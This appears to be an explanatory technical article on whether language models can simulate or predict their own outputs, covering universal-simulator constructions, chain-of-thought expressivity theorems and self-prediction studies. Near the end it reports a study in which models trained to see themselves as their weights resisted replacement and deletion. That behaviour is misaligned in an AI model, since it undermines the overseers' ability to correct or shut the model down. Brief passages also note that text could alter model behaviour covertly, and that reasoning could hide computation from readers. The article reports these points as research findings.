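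Much of the simulation happens before the forward pass starts, because whoever prepares the embedding has to multiply the target's matrices along every path. For target 3, where the copy's weights have changed, someone has to rebuild the embedding before the simulator can run the copy. In the small example, changing one value weight in the first layer can change 16 of the 36 numbers, since half of all paths go through that head. A user cannot rebuild the embedding by typing a prompt, because the embedding is part of the network, so the simulator could not act on an instruction such as "round every weight to four bits".

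The main theorem also leaves out parts of real transformers. Liu and colleagues extend it to residual connections, which add a layer's result to the existing vector, by treating each one as an additional head. They also extend it to gated feed-forward steps, a common variant that multiplies two intermediate results together. If these steps have r intermediate numbers, the sufficient width grows as (2Hr)^L (d_in + d). With r = 4, this expression is 8,192 for the small example, ignoring constants and residual connections.

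Layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard average and spread, breaks the construction. Every embedding matrix maps an all-zero input vector to zeros, so the simulator gives the same output on that input whichever target is loaded. But learned offsets in a target's final normalization can give it any output on that input, so changing the embedding alone cannot reproduce all such targets.

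Universality of this kind is also no evidence that a network has learned to simulate anything. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights and the same width m is universal with probability 1. They tested this version and the one with weights of 0 and 1 by training only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. For the task of checking whether parentheses balance, the models had two layers with four heads each and a width of 1,024, compared with 96 in a standard design. The version with weights of 0 and 1 reached 100 percent accuracy, and the random version reached 94.4 percent.

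A harder task required the network to find the previous occurrence of a token, take the token after it, and repeat this up to four times. The attention-only version with weights of 0 and 1 scored between 30 and 39 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. With residual connections and layer normalization, it scored 100 percent. So training can find an embedding that solves a small task, even in a design the theorem does not cover. The evidence that the simulator can run an existing transformer is the proof, since the experiments did not load one into the simulator and compare the two.

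### Weights supplied along with the input

*On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention* (Dutta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that needs no specially prepared embedding. It takes the target's weight matrices and input as one long sequence of numbers and carries out the target's calculations on them.

A single-head attention layer outputs softmax(XAXᵀ)XV, where X is the input with one row for each token, A combines the query and key matrices, and V is the value matrix. The simulator has separate groups of layers for transposing a matrix, multiplying two matrices and applying softmax. It multiplies X by A, multiplies the result by the transpose of X to get the attention scores, applies softmax, and multiplies by XV. Three of these multiplications have to happen in sequence, and each takes three layers, so simulating one attention layer takes at least nine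 layers.

The simulator needs more heads for longer inputs, but not more layers. A matrix multiplication uses one attention pattern for each row of the first matrix, one for each column of the second, and one for each entry of the result. For a text of 100 tokens, the simulator needs 10,200 patterns to compute the 100 by 100 table of attention scores, which the target computes with one head.

Dutta and colleagues extend the construction to layers with several heads and a feed-forward step, though without layer normalization. They simulate a two-layer target by connecting two simulators in series. This method avoids the exponential width of Liu and colleagues' simulator, but the resulting simulator is at least nine times as deep as its target, so simulating a 48-layer target would take at least 432 layers.

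The simulated transformers are encoders, in which every token can draw on the whole text, not the kind that generate text. Dutta and colleagues wrote the simulator in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to steps a transformer can carry out. In a small test, the simulator's outputs matched those of an ordinary calculation except for tiny rounding errors.

### Training a small model inside a larger one's pass

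The simulators described above all run a target whose weights stay fixed. *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator, TinT, that also trains its target, which makes it the closest existing construction to target 4. TinT has fewer than 2 billion weights. In one forward pass, it runs a language model of 125 million weights on training text, updates that model's weights, and uses the updated model to answer a question.

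A larger model can run a smaller one whose weights are built into its own, but it cannot train the smaller model this way, because a network cannot change its own weights during a pass. For training, the smaller model's weights have to be among the activations, where later layers can read and change them. TinT receives these weights as prefix embeddings, extra vectors placed before the text, which give each layer of the simulator the weights it needs.

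Attention then does the multiplication. Multiplying a vector x by a weight matrix means taking the dot product of x with each row of the matrix, and an attention score is also a dot product. If the prefix vectors contain the rows of the matrix and the text position contains x, the attention scores are the entries of the product. This requires attention without softmax, but Panigrahi and colleagues prove that a softmax layer with twice as many heads and one extra token can approximate it as closely as desired.

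This method greatly reduces the number of weights the simulator needs. For a model of width 768, computing a single dot product with feed-forward steps would take at least 6.4 million weights, and the whole simulator would need trillions. Computing the same dot product with attention to prefix vectors takes 1.7 million. Panigrahi and colleagues reduce the total further by packing four rows into each prefix vector, which makes the simulator four times as wide as its target, and by dividing each dot product among many heads.

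TinT has a module for each part of a training step:

- **Forward.** The module runs the small model on the training text and compares its predictions with the actual next tokens.
- **Backward.** The module carries out the backward pass through the small model's layers.
- **Update.** The module changes the weights in the prefix vectors in the direction that reduces the error.

The simulator then runs the small model again with its new weights, this time on the question. To compute those weights, it has to compare each prediction with the token that follows, but ordinary text-generating models can't look ahead in the text. TinT therefore lets positions in the training text use information from later ones.

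The weights divide almost equally among the three modules. The total is about eight to ten times the size of the target, as the figures for OPT, a family of open language models from Meta, show:

| Target | Weights in the simulator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1.2 billion | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 3.4 billion | 9.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 10.8 billion | 8.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 21.8 billion | 8.1 |

The ratio is this low because TinT only approximates the backward calculation. An exact version would be orders of magnitude larger. For layer normalization, for example, the exact formula requires multiplications that would add a lot to the simulator's size, so TinT normalizes a vector twice, once as it is and once after a small nudge, and divides the difference between the results by the size of the nudge.

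TinT makes a larger simplification in how it handles attention. Changing a weight can affect the model's error by changing the vectors that attention mixes together or the proportions of the mixture, and TinT ignores the effect on the proportions. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that this makes little difference if each position attends mostly to one other. TinT also updates only the value matrices in the attention layers, not the query and key matrices.

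To find out how much these shortcuts matter, Panigrahi and colleagues compared simulated fine-tuning with real fine-tuning of the same small model. In one test, they used the first part of each Wikipedia article for training and measured perplexity on the rest. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. With 30 percent of the text for training, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a perplexity of 25.6 without fine-tuning, 24.9 with real fine-tuning and 25.1 with simulated fine-tuning. With 90 percent, the figures were 23.3, 22.2 and 22.6. In both cases, the simulation achieved more than half of the improvement from real fine-tuning.

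They also tested OPT-125M on seven classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. The model trained either on only the text of the question or on 32 examples with answers. The table gives the average accuracy in percent and includes a model about as large as the simulator for comparison.

| Model | No examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M without training | 68.6 | 50.5 |
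| OPT-125M with real fine-tuning | 73.2 | 74.6 |
| OPT-125M with simulated fine-tuning | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| OPT-1.3B without training | 57.5 | 75.3 |

Simulated fine-tuning helped about as much as real fine-tuning, and slightly more with 32 examples. But similar average accuracy is not enough for target 4, because two models can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. Panigrahi and colleagues did not report how often the simulated and the real fine-tuned model gave the same answer. The two end up with different weights because the simulation uses approximate updates.

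Panigrahi and colleagues simulated at most three training steps because each step requires another round of forward, backward and update layers. Using the same weights in every round would keep the simulator from getting larger, but a pass would still have to go through the rounds in order. The training run on 500 customer-service emails in the previous section had 63 steps, so a simulator of this design would need 63 rounds to reproduce it in one pass. Written reasoning could spread those rounds over many passes.

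### How large a copy fits

At TinT's ratios, a network with 100 billion weights would have room to train and run a model with about 10 to 12 billion, if it used its weights for nothing else and had enough layers. Running the model without training it would require only the forward module, which is about a third of the total, so the model could be about three times as large. In both cases, the simulated model is much smaller than the network that simulates it.

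Better engineering could reduce the overhead, but the diagonal proof shows that it can't eliminate the overhead for a simulator that must handle every target of a given shape. A network could still run a smaller model that resembles it and use that model's answer to estimate its own. The estimate's accuracy would depend on how often the two models agree, which none of these constructions addresses.

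They also do not show that trained language models contain simulators. In each case, researchers worked out by hand the simulator's weights or, for the random transformers, the embedding that would make them work. Panigrahi and colleagues argue that existing models could plausibly fine-tune a smaller internal model as they read. They consider this a safety concern because a harmful text could then change a model's behavior without anyone changing its weights. Their evidence is that TinT, a transformer of moderate size, can do this, but TinT is not a standard transformer. It looks ahead in the training text, and someone has to supply the small model's weights as prefix vectors. An ordinary language model would have to learn from predicting text both the small model and how to train it. Dutta and colleagues leave for future work whether training can produce even their simulator of a single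 layer.

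## The case that written reasoning supplies the missing computation

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can do more computation than one pass allows. A model with 48 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning goes through 48,000 layers before it starts its answer. The simulators in the previous section needed more layers or more width than their targets. Written reasoning lets a network go through more layers in sequence without being any larger.

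### How written tokens add depth

Within a pass, information moves only upward through the layers. Attention lets a position use results from earlier positions, but each layer can fetch only what lower layers computed there. No layer in the same pass can therefore use a result that first appears at layer 48, the last layer. The software adds the token produced by the pass to the text, and the next pass takes it in at layer 1 and has 48 more layers to build on it. Only this token carries information from the last layer back to the first, and it holds about 17 bits.

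Suppose five cups stand in a row and a text lists 1,000 swaps. Someone who writes down the order after every swap only has to apply one swap at a time to the last order written. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can work this way on any task that a finite automaton can do. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states (here the 120 possible orders of the cups), reads its input one item at a time and changes state by a fixed rule. The transformer writes one token per item and one more for the answer. If a standard conjecture is true, transformers of fixed depth cannot do some of these tasks in one pass when the input can have any length.

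### Running a Turing machine in writing

A Turing machine adds memory to a finite automaton, in the form of an unlimited tape of cells. A head reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves at most one cell left or right. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can carry out t steps of any Turing machine by writing t tokens, and then write the machine's output. For yes-or-no problems with inputs of length n, they state the result as

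TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)).

The left side is the set of problems that some Turing machine can solve in a number of steps proportional to t(n). The right side is the set that some transformer can solve with about that many chain-of-thought tokens.

The tape is the difficult part, because a transformer cannot go back and change a token it has written. Each token therefore records one change to the tape, and the transformer reconstructs the cell it needs from the list of changes. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the procedure in three steps: add up the head's moves to find where it is now, find the last time it was there, and read the symbol it wrote. Here are three tokens from such a list:

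| Token | Head's position | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 0 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | Cell 1 | 0 | Right |
| 3 | Cell 2 | 1 | Left |

The head is now at cell 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Token 2 records the last visit to that cell, so the symbol there is 0. Attention retrieves that symbol within one pass, and a feed-forward step looks up the machine's next move.

The proof uses a slightly idealized transformer. Its attention spreads evenly over the best-matching positions and ignores all others, and the precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) contains a version in which every weight has one of three values. There, the number of tokens is still proportional to t, but the number of layers grows with the logarithm of t.

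Merrill and Sabharwal also prove an upper bound on the computation that chain-of-thought can add. A Turing machine can reproduce t tokens of reasoning about an n-token input in about n² + t² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound is quadratic because the transformer makes n + t passes and in each one compares the current token with at most n + t others. For a 1,000-token question and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, each attention head makes at most 121 million comparisons.

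Together, the two results imply that one fixed transformer can simulate any other from its description, however deep the other is. Given a description of a network and a question, a Turing machine can compute the network's answer, and a transformer can carry out that machine's steps in writing. The transformer can also simulate a copy with changed weights or a whole training run. This does not conflict with the diagonal proof, because the simulator writes more tokens than its target does.

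If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal add that generating that many tokens with a large transformer would probably be impractical. Their constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

### Loops, latent reasoning and padding

A model can also do extra computation without writing any reasoning. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Another form of latent reasoning feeds the network's final vector back in as the next input, in place of a token. Both methods add depth, while padding the input with blank tokens gives the network more positions to work on in parallel but no more depth.

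*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* proves that padding lets transformers of fixed depth solve exactly the problems in TC0, which are those solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) finds that this result holds for different kinds of attention and different widths, and that expressive power depends instead on depth and numerical precision. Padding, such as a row of dots after a question, therefore lets a model do more computation in parallel, but doesn't let it carry out the successive steps of a training run.

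Loops can be much quicker than writing. In the cup example, a looped transformer can combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one result is left. With 1,024 swaps this takes 10 rounds, while writing the order after each swap takes 1,024 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that about log n loops are enough to simulate any finite automaton on inputs of length n, and to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph of n points. Under standard conjectures, about log n written tokens are not enough for either task, and a transformer that relied on extra width instead of loops would need its width to grow faster than any fixed power of n.

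| Added to a transformer of fixed depth | Problems it can then solve |
|---|---|
| Blank tokens, up to any fixed power of n | Exactly TC0 |
| About log n written tokens | Only problems in TC0 |
| The same blank tokens and about log n loops | Exactly TC1, which allows circuits of depth log n |
| Written tokens, up to any fixed power of n | Exactly P |

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, explain the difference in terms of circuits. A model can evaluate a circuit in writing one gate at a time, so the number of tokens grows with the number of gates, whereas a looped model can evaluate a whole level at once, so the number of loops grows only with the circuit's depth. If the software picks tokens at random, a model that writes can also use sampling to estimate some quantities that a looped model without randomness probably cannot.

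The difference is very large when the circuit is a neural network. A network with 100 layers and 100 billion weights performs 200 billion operations per token, but only the 100 layers have to run in sequence. The number of steps in a written simulation grows with the number of operations, while in a looped simulation it grows only with the number of layers. To achieve this, the looped simulator must be wide enough to hold the results of a whole layer, and it needs the target's weights, so it faces the size problem from the previous section.

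In *Looped Transformers*, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) point to a similar condition in a well-known result that m loops can reproduce m written steps. The looped model in that proof also has m extra token positions, wider vectors and more attention heads, so the loops do not account for all of its power. They also report that a model with a 12-layer block used twice averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for a model with 24 separate layers trained on the same amount of text. The looped model was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40.

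### The chain-of-thought hierarchy theorem

There might be some length of reasoning beyond which more writing never helps. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that there is not. For any ε > 0, and any r(n) that is at least n and grows in a reasonably regular way,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)).

The symbol means that the right side contains everything on the left and more. For example, there is a problem that a transformer can solve by writing about n^1.01 tokens but that no transformer can solve by writing only about n.

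The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem for Turing machines. Since transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other,

CoT(r) ⊆ TIME(r³) ⊊ TIME(r⁹) ⊆ CoT(r⁹).

This already shows that r⁹ tokens can solve more problems than r tokens. To bring the exponent down from 9 to just above 1, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran use a padding argument, which makes a long computation look short by lengthening its input. Take r(n) = n and suppose, for contradiction, that n tokens can solve everything that n² tokens can. Consider any problem that a transformer solves with n³ tokens, and an input of 100 tokens. Ignoring constants, the argument goes as follows:

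1. Add 100^1.5 = 1,000 stars to the input, which makes it 1,100 tokens long.
2. The transformer ignores the stars and solves the problem with 100³ = 1,000,000 tokens, as before. This is less than the square of the new length, which is 1,210,000, so n² tokens are enough for the lengthened problem.
3. By the supposition, n tokens are then enough too, so a second transformer solves the lengthened problem with about 1,100 tokens.
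4. Build a third transformer that takes the original input, writes the 1,000 stars itself and continues like the second one. It needs about 2,100 tokens in all, well under 100² = 10,000.

So n² tokens can solve everything that n³ tokens can, and by assumption n tokens can as well. Repeating the argument raises the exponent from 3 to 5 and then to 9, which contradicts the first result. A smaller ε requires more repetitions.

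The more familiar proof of a hierarchy theorem is the diagonal argument, which needs a universal simulator. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran avoid it because they see "no conceptually clean notion" of a transformer that takes another transformer as input and simulates it. A Turing machine has a list of simple rules that another machine can follow one by one, but a transformer's layers, attention heads and learned weights offer no obvious format for step-by-step simulation.

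The universal transformer that Liu and colleagues designed in the same year would not have helped with this proof, because it does not read its target as text and covers only one pass. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran also mention a less direct route, which has no guarantee of efficiency. A Turing machine can run Python and a standard machine-learning library, load a transformer from its saved file and execute it, and another transformer can simulate that Turing machine. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, had already designed a looped transformer that reads instructions from its input. So a transformer can take another as input, but Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran lacked a natural and efficient way to do it.

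The hierarchy theorem requires r(n) to be at least n. The case of shorter reasoning, including a predictor that answers in one pass, is open. The TC0 limit separates one pass from long reasoning only if TC0 is smaller than P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta list as an open question.

### Replacing one large transformer with many small ones

Many passes can also make up for a simulator that accepts less text than its target. Yu and Alman (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, prove that O(N²/M²) calls to a transformer that takes M tokens can replace one transformer that takes N tokens. Here N and M count tokens, not weights. The bound is quadratic because attention compares every token with every other. To process 100,000 tokens with a transformer that takes 1,000, we can divide the text into 100 blocks. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of blocks to compare, so the number of calls is some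 constant times 10,000.

Under a standard conjecture, no method can do much better in the worst case. But if each token attends only to a short stretch of recent text, O(N/M) calls are enough, which is a constant times 100 in this example. If the small transformer has as many layers and heads as the large one, its vectors must be wider than the large one's by a factor proportional to the number of layers.

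The method does not reduce the total arithmetic. It also relies on outside software, which a model reasoning in text does not have, to store the large transformer's weights, pass the right ones to the small transformer at every call, and combine the results.

### What a simulation by hand would cost

The theorems show that a written simulation is possible in principle, but it could take decades. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights tries to work out what a four-bit copy of itself would answer, and writes one token for each arithmetic operation. The copy needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one output token from one input token. At 100 tokens per second, the model would take 2 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 63 years, to simulate that one output token.

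The model would have to write for nearly 1,270 years to simulate processing a 20-token question. Fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of customer-service emails takes 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, so simulating it would require 19 million years of writing.

The model would also have to write almost without error. At one mistake per billion tokens, it would make about 200 mistakes in the first 63 years, and one wrong number could corrupt every later result that depends on it. To have an even chance of making no mistakes in that time, it would need an error rate of at most one per 290 billion tokens. The text would fill a million-token window 200,000 times. The model would also need the copy's weights, which it cannot read and which would not fit in the prompt.

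Writing for 63 years would also be an inefficient use of the model's own computation. The model performs 2 × 10¹¹ operations to write each token, and each token records only one of the copy's operations. In total, the model would perform 4 × 10²² operations, not counting attention over such a long text. That is enough computation to train the model on about 67 billion tokens.

One token per operation is a pessimistic estimate, since a pass can do many operations at once. If the model wrote down only the outputs of the copy's layers, it would need far fewer tokens. With 100 layers and a width of about 9,100, that is about 910,000 numbers, or two and a half hours of writing at one token each. But every pass would then have to do thousands of multiplications with the copy's weights, so the model would need those weights in a form its own layers could use.

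Faster writing would help as well. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer built to execute computer programs, which it can run for millions of steps in seconds. Even at 30,000 tokens per second, 2 × 10¹¹ tokens would take 77 days. Tzamos contrasts this transformer with ordinary language models, which in March 2026 could solve research-level mathematics but struggled with long calculations unless they had outside tools. With such tools, a model could have other software load the changed weights and run the copy with the usual amount of computation, but the copy would then run outside the model.

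A model with unchanged weights can find its own answer without any of this arithmetic. It can write "octopus" and then read off the second letter. The network's own passes produce the answer, so written reasoning makes target 1 easy, though the surrounding words may affect the answer. For target 2, the model can write out the reasoning in full and read the conclusion. For targets 3 and 4, the model's own passes use the wrong weights.

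### Why reasoning makes a model harder to predict

Reasoning gives the predictor more computation, but it also gives more to the model whose answer we want to predict. A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens before answering goes through 100,100 layers, which is plenty to work out what it would say without reasoning. But people who use a reasoning model usually want to know what it will say *after* reasoning, and that takes 100,100 layers as well. The predictor needs more than 1,000 tokens to go through that reasoning and then report on it. If it gets 1,100, the model can also use 1,100 before answering, so the predictor still has too few.

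This regress stops if the target's reasoning has a fixed length. A model that can write 3,000 tokens can go through 1,000 tokens of reasoning and have 2,000 left to examine the result. It has no tokens left for this if its prediction must be as short as the reasoning it predicts. Under target 2, it has only one pass.

The hierarchy theorem rules out a general method for shortening such predictions. For some problems, no transformer that writes about n tokens can always match the answers of one that writes n^1.01. The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and many questions are easier. A model may reason for 500 tokens about whether 91 is prime and then give an answer it could have given in one pass. Researchers can erase the written steps to check how much an answer depends on them.

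Randomness limits prediction even when the predictor can do all the reasoning. Suppose a model recommends the first of two flats in 70 percent of its runs and the second in 30 percent. A trial run and the real run then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A predictor that knew the percentages could always say "the first" and be right 70 percent of the time, but it would take many trial runs to estimate them.

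The length of the written reasoning may also understate how much computation a predictor has to match. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs a transformer that loops through L steps of a computation for each token it writes. With L = 10, the model performs 10,000 successive steps to write 1,000 tokens, and a reader sees only one in ten of those steps. The construction assumes that the right starting values are already in the model's memory. Zhou and Lu only conjecture that the written reasoning of practical models could hide serial computation in this way.

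## The case that a network can know what it would do without simulating itself

People predict their own behavior without simulating their brains. Someone who hates flying can say at once that she would take the train to Berlin. The simulators and written calculations described so far aim to reproduce a network's exact output. The third reply to the argument is that a network can often predict what it would do with much less than an exact simulation.

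Zhang and colleagues say true introspection requires a system to simulate its own operation, and they call the partial self-knowledge of current models "quasi-introspection". Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that a model's report about itself is accurate and that the internal state it describes helped cause the report. Their example is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. A model does not receive this setting as input, but it can read its own text, which the setting affects. At a low temperature, Google's Gemini correctly estimated from its consistent replies that the setting was low. Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants fails the test because it included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini cannot do. The account probably imitated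 what human writers say.

How accurate a network's self-prediction must be depends on its purpose. A rough prediction is enough to tell a user whether the model would refuse a request. An agent that rewrites itself needs more accuracy. Zhang and colleagues warn that if such an agent's self-model is only approximate, its changes may damage whatever the self-model leaves out.

A network could roughly predict what it would do by running the circuits it would use anyway, recalling a fact about its habits, or guessing from the kind of system it is.

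### Shared machinery

When a network is asked how it would answer another question, it already runs that question through its usual layers and weights (see the second section). To report a property of its answer, such as the second letter of the sea animal it would name, it only needs enough spare layers to work out that property.

Some properties of a model's answer can be predicted from its activations well before the last layer. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) recorded the activations at layer 18 of Llama 3.1-8B, a 32-layer model, after it had read a prompt but before it had written anything. They trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict whether the model would refuse. The classifier made confident predictions for 83 percent of a mixture of malicious and harmless requests, and over 90 percent of those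 predictions were correct. A transformer can compute a weighted sum in a single layer, and Llama 3.1-8B has 14 more layers after layer 18.

The experiment shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because the classifier was an outside tool. *Strangers to Themselves* suggests that fine-tuning can teach a model to report a property of its answer to a single prompt, because the pass that produces the answer already represents that property.

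Engineers have built predictors that share parts with the models they predict. In speculative decoding, a method for generating text faster, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in parallel. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) describes a version in which the two models share some layers. The software runs those layers once and uses the results for both drafting and checking.

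*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes models' success at predicting themselves to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. This would not require the model to be aware of how it processes a question.

### Stored self-descriptions

Some questions about a network, such as "How often do you abandon a correct answer when a user objects?", concern its behavior across many conversations. A single pass can't compute that rate, because measuring it to within about three percentage points takes around 1,000 trial conversations. But if training has stored the rate in the weights, the network can recall it in one pass, just as it recalls that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

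A network can store such facts in very few parameters. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, fine-tuned models to take risks or to write insecure code, without training them to describe themselves. The models could often describe their new habit when asked. This required only a rank-1 change to one matrix in one layer, meaning a change that is the product of one column and one row of numbers. In the 1,600-wide model from the first section, the column and row would contain 8,000 numbers, while the matrix has 10.2 million. With a rank-1 change, the risk-taking model described itself correctly in every test response, and the insecure-code model did so in 85 percent.

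In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to choose either risky or safe options and examined what the training added to its activations. The additions lay along nearly the same line whatever the text, even for a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For the model trained to choose safe options, the tokens that best matched this direction included "cautious" and "lowering". Wang and colleagues suggest that the added vector pushes the network toward a general concept it already had. If so, the safe model chooses more cautiously and calls itself cautious without storing a separate fact about itself.

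Training can also change a model's habit without giving it a usable description of that habit. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, fine-tuned a model to avoid five ingredients, including garlic and butter. Its compliance rose from 4 to about 90 percent, but when asked to list what it would avoid, it named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training. It did better when asked which ingredients it would use for a particular dish. Those answers predicted its behavior with 87.8 percent accuracy, compared with 77.4 percent for guessing from how often it avoided each ingredient. We would expect this if the model could apply its cooking habits to a given dish but had no list of them to recall. The accuracy figures call for some caution because they come from outputs that avoided garlic only 19 percent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with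 90 percent compliance.

### Rules of thumb

Someone who has never used a particular chatbot can guess that it will refuse to help build a bomb but will explain photosynthesis. A model can make the same guess about itself from what it has learned about AI assistants in general. *Strangers to Themselves* concludes that models' descriptions of their own behavior consist mostly of this generic knowledge.

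Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then sent them the requests in fresh conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95.7 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 98.8 percent on requests it rarely or never refused, but 77.8 percent on those it refused between 20 and 40 percent of the time. A rule of thumb would produce this pattern, but so might using some of the same computation to predict a refusal as to refuse, since the model could read the request when it made the prediction.

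### A distribution, a word and a yes-or-no answer

How much a predictor has to compute depends on what we ask it for. Suppose a network that has to name a sea animal chooses among four words, each of them one token. Two cheaper predictors estimate its probabilities:

| | Octopus | Shark | Whale | Dolphin | Likeliest word | Probably a mammal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Octopus | No |
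| Predictor A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Octopus | No |
| Predictor B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Shark | No |

Speculative decoding provides a way to score the estimated distributions. If p(x) is the network's probability for a word and q(x) is the predictor's, the overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two over all words:

α = Σ min(p(x), q(x)).

Predictor A scores 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.90, and predictor B scores 0.80. *LK Losses* (2026) shows that this score is the average chance that the large model accepts a draft token when the software picks tokens at random. It reaches 1 only if the two distributions are identical. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains that if the software always picks the most likely token, the draft model only has to predict that token. Predictor A is then as good as the network. Predictor B names the wrong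 animal but still gets the question about mammals right.

The questions also allow different amounts of error. Before softmax, the network's scores for "octopus" and "shark" differ by ln(0.50/0.30), or about 0.51. A predictor will therefore put "octopus" first as long as each of its scores is off by less than half of that, about 0.26. The odds against a mammal are 0.80 to 0.20, so the predictor gets that question right as long as each score is off by less than ln(4)/2, or about 0.69. To match the whole distribution, it must get every difference between scores exactly right.

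A less detailed question can more often be estimated with little computation, but even a yes-or-no question can be hard. The diagonal proof in the second section concerned networks that answer only yes or no. Whether a 1,000-word story will contain an even number of letters is also a yes-or-no question, and the answer depends on every word in the story.

The exact wording of a long answer is also hard to read from a network's current state. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict the tokens a model would write later from its activations. The classifiers predicted the token eight places ahead about as well as guessing from token frequencies. Ashok and May's classifiers could often predict a refusal before its first word, because they did not have to predict how the model would phrase it.

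### Why training might reward self-prediction

Language models learn by predicting the next token of existing text, some of which is now written by language models. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* imagines GPT learning from conversations that include more and more of its own words, and asks whether it might start to notice that it is the speaker. This could help it predict the text, because a model that recognizes the work of a similar model can continue the text as it would write it itself, instead of working out what a human author would say. The post also speculates that models will become more self-aware as the feedback from their outputs becomes faster and richer. A model dealing with other agents also has to predict agents that are predicting it, which *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* gives as another reason to expect self-prediction.

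The incentive to learn a self-model is weaker than it first appears. Training rewards a model for matching the probabilities of the text's source. If the text was sampled from the model's own current probabilities, they already match, so training on it changes nothing on average. The only model-written text it can learn from is therefore by other models, usually earlier ones, and any self-model it acquires this way describes its predecessors and related models.

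A model can also continue text written by a related model using its usual circuits, without representing that the two are alike. Training would reward it for *reporting* what it would write only if the training text included such reports next to the behavior they describe. *Strangers to Themselves* argues that neither learning from text nor later training on human preferences rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. If so, training on text by and about language models mainly improves a model's rules of thumb about such models.

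### What happens when the weights change

A stored description comes from past training, so further training may make it false. *Strangers to Themselves* fine-tuned models on records of their own behavior, and the resulting models partly described how they had behaved before the fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues' explanation offers a reply. If fine-tuning pushes the whole network toward caution, the self-description changes together with the behavior. Learning a self-description can even help make it true. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on plain statements about what "I" refers to that mentioned no preferences or intentions. Models that learned they are their weight file became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace those weights and delete every copy. But Agarwal's model shows that behavior can change without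 a matching change in the self-description.

Even where the reply works, it only helps the modified network describe itself. The original network does not contain the added vector, so when it is asked how a more cautious copy would answer, it can use only its old self-description and any information in the prompt about the change.

Shared machinery has the same limitation, because it uses the present weights. If the change is small, the present answer may still be a good guess. For example, if rounding the weights to four bits changed 3 answers in 100, a network that always predicted "the same as now" would be right 97 percent of the time. But it would miss all 3 changed answers, which are usually the ones we want to know about. Finding them requires estimating the effect of the change, and a later section examines whether a linear estimate can do this with little compute.

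Rules of thumb fail when a network behaves unusually for its kind. Having the model rate its confidence in each prediction can partly address this. In Gondil's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 85 percent of its predictions the highest confidence rating, and 98.3 percent of those were right, compared with only 76.3 percent for Llama 3.1 405B. Confidence ratings also don't help when the model has no information about a habit, because it then has no basis for lowering its confidence in the usual rule.

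### Which targets each route can reach

| Target | Shared machinery | Stored self-description | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Its own one-pass answer | Yes, if enough layers remain | For general habits | For typical behavior |
| 2. Its own answer after reasoning | If the answer is already settled before the reasoning starts | For general habits | For typical behavior |
| 3. The answer of a copy with a stated weight change | Only if the answer stays the same or changes in a known way | Only if the habit survives the change | If the change has a familiar effect |
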